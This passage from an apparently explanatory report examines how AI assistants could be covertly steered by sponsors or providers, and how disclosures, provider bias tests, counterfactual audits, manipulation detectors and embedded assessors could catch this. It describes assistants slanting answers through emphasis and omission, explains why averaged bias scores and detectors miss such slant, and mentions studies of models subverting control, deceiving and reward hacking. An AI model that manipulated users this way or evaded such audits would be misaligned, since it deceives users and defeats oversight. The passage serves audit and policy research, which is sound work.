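The two results can be compared roughly by the share of the chatbot's effect that each disclosure removed. The persuading chatbot raised sponsored choices about 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance, and the warning and labels removed 5.7 of those points, or 14%. The margin of error runs from a 36% reduction to a small increase. The intent disclosure removed about half of the political effect, with a margin of error from roughly a third to 70%. These ranges barely overlap, so the disclosures probably differed in effect, although choosing a book and changing an opinion are very different outcomes.

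Part of the reason may be what people learned. The British card warned people about the whole conversation, while the book labels did not cover the caveats about rival books. Book buyers also saw a general warning, though, so the two disclosures differed less than the word "label" suggests. But the buyers did not see the chatbot's instructions or learn that it had been ordered to conceal anything, and learning of such an order is a strong reason for distrust.

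The British participants could also correct for the bias more easily. They knew which position the chatbot favoured and could return to their original opinion. Someone comparing unfamiliar novels has no earlier opinion to return to but still has to choose a book, so they may take the sponsored one even if they recognise the sales pitch.

Low stakes are a less convincing explanation. Most book buyers would have given up their book for a dollar, so they had little reason to resist. But the British participants did not consider their assigned issues especially important either, and their answers had no consequences.

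Nobody has tested these explanations separately. A researcher could show book buyers the chatbot's actual instructions, or show people in a political conversation only a "Sponsored" label. Until such tests are done, the evidence supports intent disclosure for political persuasion, but not the general claim that such disclosure works better than labels.

### What a usable disclosure would contain

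For a sponsored answer about high rents, a fuller notice might read:

> A builders' association pays us to increase support for new construction. We have told the assistant to recommend building first and to keep its account of rent control short. This affects the order of the options below and the whole paragraph on rent control.

This invented notice identifies the sponsor, the aim, the instruction and the places in the answer that they affect. A real one would give the association's name. The aim and instruction are the best supported, because the British card added both. That card did not name a sponsor, so the benefit of naming one in a chat is unknown, but a name would let users look up the sponsor's interests. Marking the affected places helps users decide what to check. When the influence is an omission, the notice has to identify what is missing, which a label on a sentence can't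 do. The same format would work for an owner's instructions, with the company's name in place of the sponsor's.

Users may stop reading such notices. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness" when people see too many, and the AI notices that Article 50 requires may add to the problem because they tell most users nothing new. The British participants saw their card once and had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, yet only 79.1% of those who saw the intent disclosure recalled it correctly. A provider could limit the notice to answers that an instruction affects. This is feasible when the instruction is a system-prompt rule about rents, but much harder when the slant comes from training.

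A provider might also disclose a mild aim while pursuing a stronger one, or omit the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The EU's political advertising regulation is a partial model, since it makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their declarations and requires most advertising companies to keep records of payments for seven years. For an assistant, inspectors would also need dated copies of its instructions, because a provider can change them within minutes.

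Even an accurate notice leaves much of the influence in place. The remaining 6.3-point shift is about as large as the effect of a 200-word message by GPT-4o in the earlier British experiment, though the issues and models differed. Inattention does not fully explain the remaining shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who noticed and remembered it, which would still leave some of the effect. Part of the remaining shift may be legitimate, because people had learned accurate facts. But even if the notice named it, a sponsor with access to a widely used assistant might consider half the effect well worth paying for.

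## Testing assistants from outside for hidden slant

A disclosure rule is hard to enforce unless someone can check whether a provider's notice omits an influence. Outsiders rarely see a provider's instructions or contracts, so they mostly have to look for slant in the assistant's answers. In the most realistic test of political answers so far, researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts just before the 2026 midterms.

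### The Princeton audit

CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November, a browser extension sent political questions through each participant's account. The questions covered candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide personal details.

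Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers measured this random variation by comparing two memory-off answers. Memory-on and memory-off answers differed from each other by 0.12 standard deviations more than two memory-off answers did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party.

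The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone did not differ substantially, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, as in the two answers about rent control. The shift is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and there is no sign that anyone ordered it. But the audit shows that outsiders can detect a shift of this size in emphasis alone, and a cautious sponsor might not want a larger one.

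A test on blank accounts would have missed this slant, because a blank account has no earlier conversations for ChatGPT to draw on. Most audits don't use accounts at all. They send questions through the API, which lacks the user's memory and some of the app's instructions and tools. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) explains that API tests are attractive because they are cheaper, easier to run at scale and better at isolating the model's own behaviour. But *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites a study in which identical prompts got different responses from the API and from real users' sessions. Even with memory off, Princeton's answers were not completely impersonal, because models can often still see the user's full name and general location.

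Researchers can make these tests more controlled by inventing the users. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers opened three new ChatGPT accounts and gave one the views of a typical Republican voter and another the views of a typical Democratic voter. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether memory changes the sources an assistant cites about the midterms. Only the stored memories vary, while the question and the available search results stay the same. This makes it easier to identify what caused a difference, but an invented memory may be much more explicit about politics than a real one.

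### How providers test themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five on each topic, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason.

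Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
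|---|---|---|
| Material | About 500 prompts on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics |
| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Score | 0 to 1, lower is better | Share of pairs handled even-handedly |
| Results | GPT-4o 0.107 and o3 0.138 at worst; GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
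| Main gaps | No web search | Mostly American politics; one reply per test |

Both companies intended to repeat such tests on later models, and Anthropic had been reporting political bias results for each new model since February 2025. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test. The ranking of companies is less reliable than it looks, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. A model that scores well on single replies may still do poorly in long conversations, where Vetto found that even the best model often failed to stay neutral.

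Each company used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic checked for favouritism by having GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since models trained on similar text could overlook the same slant, so human judgement is a useful check. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how popular models discussed contentious topics.

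OpenAI also applied its method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in 20 were political, up to 0.2% of political responses could show bias. Outsiders can't check the estimate without OpenAI's records.

### Why a good average can hide a paid topic

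Anthropic's score is an average in which every pair counts equally, and its 150 topics have an average of nine pairs each. Suppose a provider that normally scores 95% sells its answers on housing to a builders' association, and the model then fails every housing pair. The overall score would fall by 95 ÷ 150, or about 0.6 percentage points, to 94.4%. That is less than the gap between Anthropic's two models. Anthropic also warns that scores fluctuate between runs, so a fall this small could be chance.

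The slant might not lower the housing score. The test compares how the model treats opposing political sides, but builders and tenants don't divide neatly into Republicans and Democrats. A model instructed to recommend construction could still write equally good essays for and against rent control on request. The slant would appear in answers to open questions about high rents, and the grader would have to notice that those answers gave other policies too little space.

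Averaging left and right scores can also hide slant, because a slant to the left on one issue can cancel out a slant to the right on another. Providers could partly fix this by publishing results for each topic. But a general test can't cover every question a sponsor might care about, and the company running the test knows which topics it has sold influence over.

### A counterfactual audit of independent answers

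A more direct approach is a counterfactual audit, a test that compares answers given with a suspected influence present and absent, all else equal. For OpenAI's promise of independent answers, the suspected influence is an advertising campaign. ChatGPT bans political advertising, so a test there would have to use a permitted advertiser with a commercial interest in the topic, such as a property-listing site. On an assistant that accepted political advertisers, the audit could work as follows:

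1. Before a builders' association starts its campaign, the auditor writes open questions about rents and others on a topic that no sponsor cares about, and publishes the plan for analysing the answers.
2. The auditor creates many accounts with the same plan, location, age and memory settings, and randomly chooses half of them to have advertisements on.
3. All accounts ask the same questions at the same times, before and after the campaign starts.
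4. Software removes the advertisements from the saved replies, so that judges can't tell the groups apart. The judges then score how strongly each answer favours construction.
5. The auditor compares how much the scores changed in each group.

Publishing the plan prevents the auditor from trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking one. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant recommendations by AI assistants, published its plan for this reason. It cited earlier research that found such audits were chronically weakened by arbitrary and undisclosed design choices. Even the choice of judging model can greatly affect the results, as it did for Maier and colleagues.

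The comparison group is necessary because the assistant may change for other reasons. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* notes that many model updates are unannounced. In the invented results below, answers became more favourable to construction in both groups.

| Average score for construction | Before the campaign | After it starts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
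| Advertisements off | 0.18 | 0.33 | +0.15 |

The estimated effect of the advertising is 0.10. The first row shows a shift of 0.25, but the second row shows that 0.15 of it would probably have happened without the campaign, perhaps because of a model update or news about housing. An auditor who looked only at the first row would attribute the whole shift to the campaign.

### How many answers an audit needs

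Detecting such a small shift takes many answers. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the auditor simply compares two groups after the campaign starts. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of answers needed in each group is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

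The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a shift of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 answers in each group. The before-and-after design needs twice as many in each of its four cells, because it combines four uncertain averages instead of two.

| Shift to detect | Answers per group, two groups | Answers per cell, before-and-after design |
|---|---|---|
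| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 785 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers. These figures also assume that every answer is independent, but answers from the same account probably resemble each other. If each account gives 20 answers and the correlation between them is 0.05, the auditor needs nearly twice as many answers, or about 3,060 from 153 accounts in each group. The Princeton researchers reduced this problem by comparing each account with itself. An auditor could do the same by turning advertisements on and off in each account, although on ChatGPT's free plan that setting affects more than the advertisements.

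If the audit finds no difference with 1,570 answers per group, the auditor could rule out a shift of 0.1 but not one of 0.05, because the margin of error is about 0.07 in either direction.

Searching for a sponsor without knowing the topic is much harder. An auditor who tested 150 topics separately at the 5% level would expect seven or eight false alarms even if every answer were honest. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all the topics at about 5% would take roughly 3,900 answers per group for each topic, or nearly 1.2 million in all. A contract, a list of advertisers or a tip from an employee could save the auditor much of this work.

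The design would also miss a general commercial slant trained into the model that both groups use. Only a comparison with an older version might reveal it. A dishonest provider could try to recognise the test accounts and give them unslanted answers, which is harder when the auditor works through real users' accounts, as Princeton did.

An auditor who tests the effect of sponsored web pages by blocking them must first find them all. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network that places promotional articles on Chinese content platforms, found that one client's articles can come from nearly two hundred accounts. Blocking only a few of these would leave the sponsor's text in both groups being compared. *GEOHunter* recommends that auditors trace who produced the cited pages, because an assistant can faithfully summarise sources that are part of a coordinated campaign. NewsGuard's audit of election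 answers did this tracing for twelve news sites.

### Why automated detectors drown in false alarms

Steered answers may be rare, and if they are, software that scans millions of answers for steering will produce mostly false alarms, even if it is accurate. Suppose a provider has steered one answer in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of steered answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are steered, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only 95 of its 5,090 flags, about 2%, are correct.

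Real detectors do worse. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well language models detect "hidden intentions", which are covert patterns in answers that can influence what users believe or do. They defined ten categories, including commercial manipulation, political manipulation, strategic vagueness and false claims of consensus. They had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, with half of the answers containing an overt example of one category.

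In the first condition, the researchers told the judge which kind of manipulation to look for, and in the second they asked only whether the answer contained any manipulation. The last column of the table applies the arithmetic above to the second condition, again assuming that one answer in 1,000 is steered.

| Judge | Missed, told the category | Missed, not told | Honest answers flagged, not told | Correct flags at 1 in 1,000 |
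|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 20% | 19% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 27% | 10% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 22% | 52% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 2% | 66% | 0.1% |

When the judges weren't told which category of manipulation to look for, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. The newer GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless answers than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative ones. Giving the judges all ten category definitions at once helped, but they still did worse than when they were told which category to look for.

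These conditions were favourable, since the manipulation was obvious, confined to a single reply and present in half of the test cases. Srivastav and colleagues say detection fails outside them because manipulation is probably rare in real use and auditors don't know in advance what form it will take. They add that nobody has agreed what an answer free of manipulation should look like for a commercial assistant. In the test, the same model produced clean and manipulated answers, so the researchers knew which was which. Simpler classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, did badly when the same manipulation appeared in a new context. One judge's written reasoning often explained away a manipulative answer as harmless.

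The term "hidden intentions" can mislead, because the categories include excessive caution and flattery, which may result from training that nobody meant to be manipulative. Srivastav and colleagues found examples of all ten categories in publicly available models, but they chose prompts likely to produce them. Their finding doesn't show how common the behaviour is or whether any provider was steering its users.

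A detector can still be useful within a counterfactual audit, because the auditor can compare how often it flags answers in each group without trusting any single flag. This works only if the auditor has a narrow target. With the hypothetical detector above, detecting steering that affects one answer in 1,000 would take about 930,000 answers per group. If the auditor asked only about rents, and the provider had steered one in five of those answers, about 55 per group would be enough.

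### What different kinds of access reveal

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public app or API | How answers differ under conditions the auditor controls | Instructions, contracts and, in the API, the user's history |
| Data donated by users | Real conversations and stored memories | What the assistant would have answered otherwise |
| Provider's logs | How common a pattern is, and when instructions changed | Independence, if the provider chooses what to hand over |
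| Advertising archive | Who advertised, and when each campaign ran | Influence that nobody recorded as an advertisement |
| Embedded assessors | Internal models, tests and training records | Anything outside the agreed scope |

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, gives users the right to a copy of their data, which they can then donate to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses data donated this way to study ChatGPT's memory. Such data shows what an assistant had stored about real people, but volunteers may differ from other users. Auditors also can't tell whether a sponsor influenced a donated answer about rents unless they have a comparable answer without the sponsor.

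An advertising archive would show when a campaign began, which the before-and-after audit needs to know. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to keep public archives of their advertisements. But an archive of labelled advertisements would not contain an instruction to an assistant to keep its answer about rent control short. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual method for auditing how platforms select advertisements, in which bots or people act out chosen user profiles while researchers record what the platform shows them.

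Investigators could learn much more from provider logs than from outside tests. Only the provider can check which system prompt was in force on the day answers changed, or whether an advertiser paid before the change. OpenAI's estimate of political bias from real traffic shows that a company can search its own records for such bias. A regulator or independent auditor would need the right to decide what to search for and to see the underlying answers.

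### Can the new embedded assessors look for steering?

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside assessors to their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

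A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's initial focus is on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

None of the published scopes mentions advertisers, political pressure or the slant of answers on contested issues. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

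This focus makes sense for catastrophic risks, but it misses cases where a provider steers its own assistant. Apollo looks for models that covertly work against their developer's intentions. A model that followed its developer's secret order to favour a sponsor would pass, because it would be doing what the developer intended.

Transluce's review of OpenAI's internal tests comes closest to an outside check for hidden slant. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training awards points). An assistant that hides a sponsor's influence would arguably be manipulating users. But Transluce will review selected alignment tests, and the terms do not mention advertising contracts or the public app's system prompts. Transluce also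 can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Critics think the access is too narrow even for its stated purpose. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Conversations with staff would matter a lot in a steering case, because an employee might know of an instruction that no alignment test was designed to find. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

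Outside evaluators may also be unable to publish everything they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

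Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report and did not get it. He then asked for a confidential copy (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic said it withheld the material because other AI developers could benefit from it. A provider could as easily call an advertising contract or a political instruction commercially sensitive, even though the public would need to know about it.

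An assessor allowed to investigate steering would need dated copies of the assistant's instructions, records of training changes, and any contracts that mention the assistant's answers. An outside audit could help the assessor decide where to look by finding that answers on one topic shifted when a campaign began. For now, Transluce can request more access during its pilot and has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined. It could ask for the instructions behind ChatGPT's answers on a single contested issue, and the public would learn whether OpenAI had refused.
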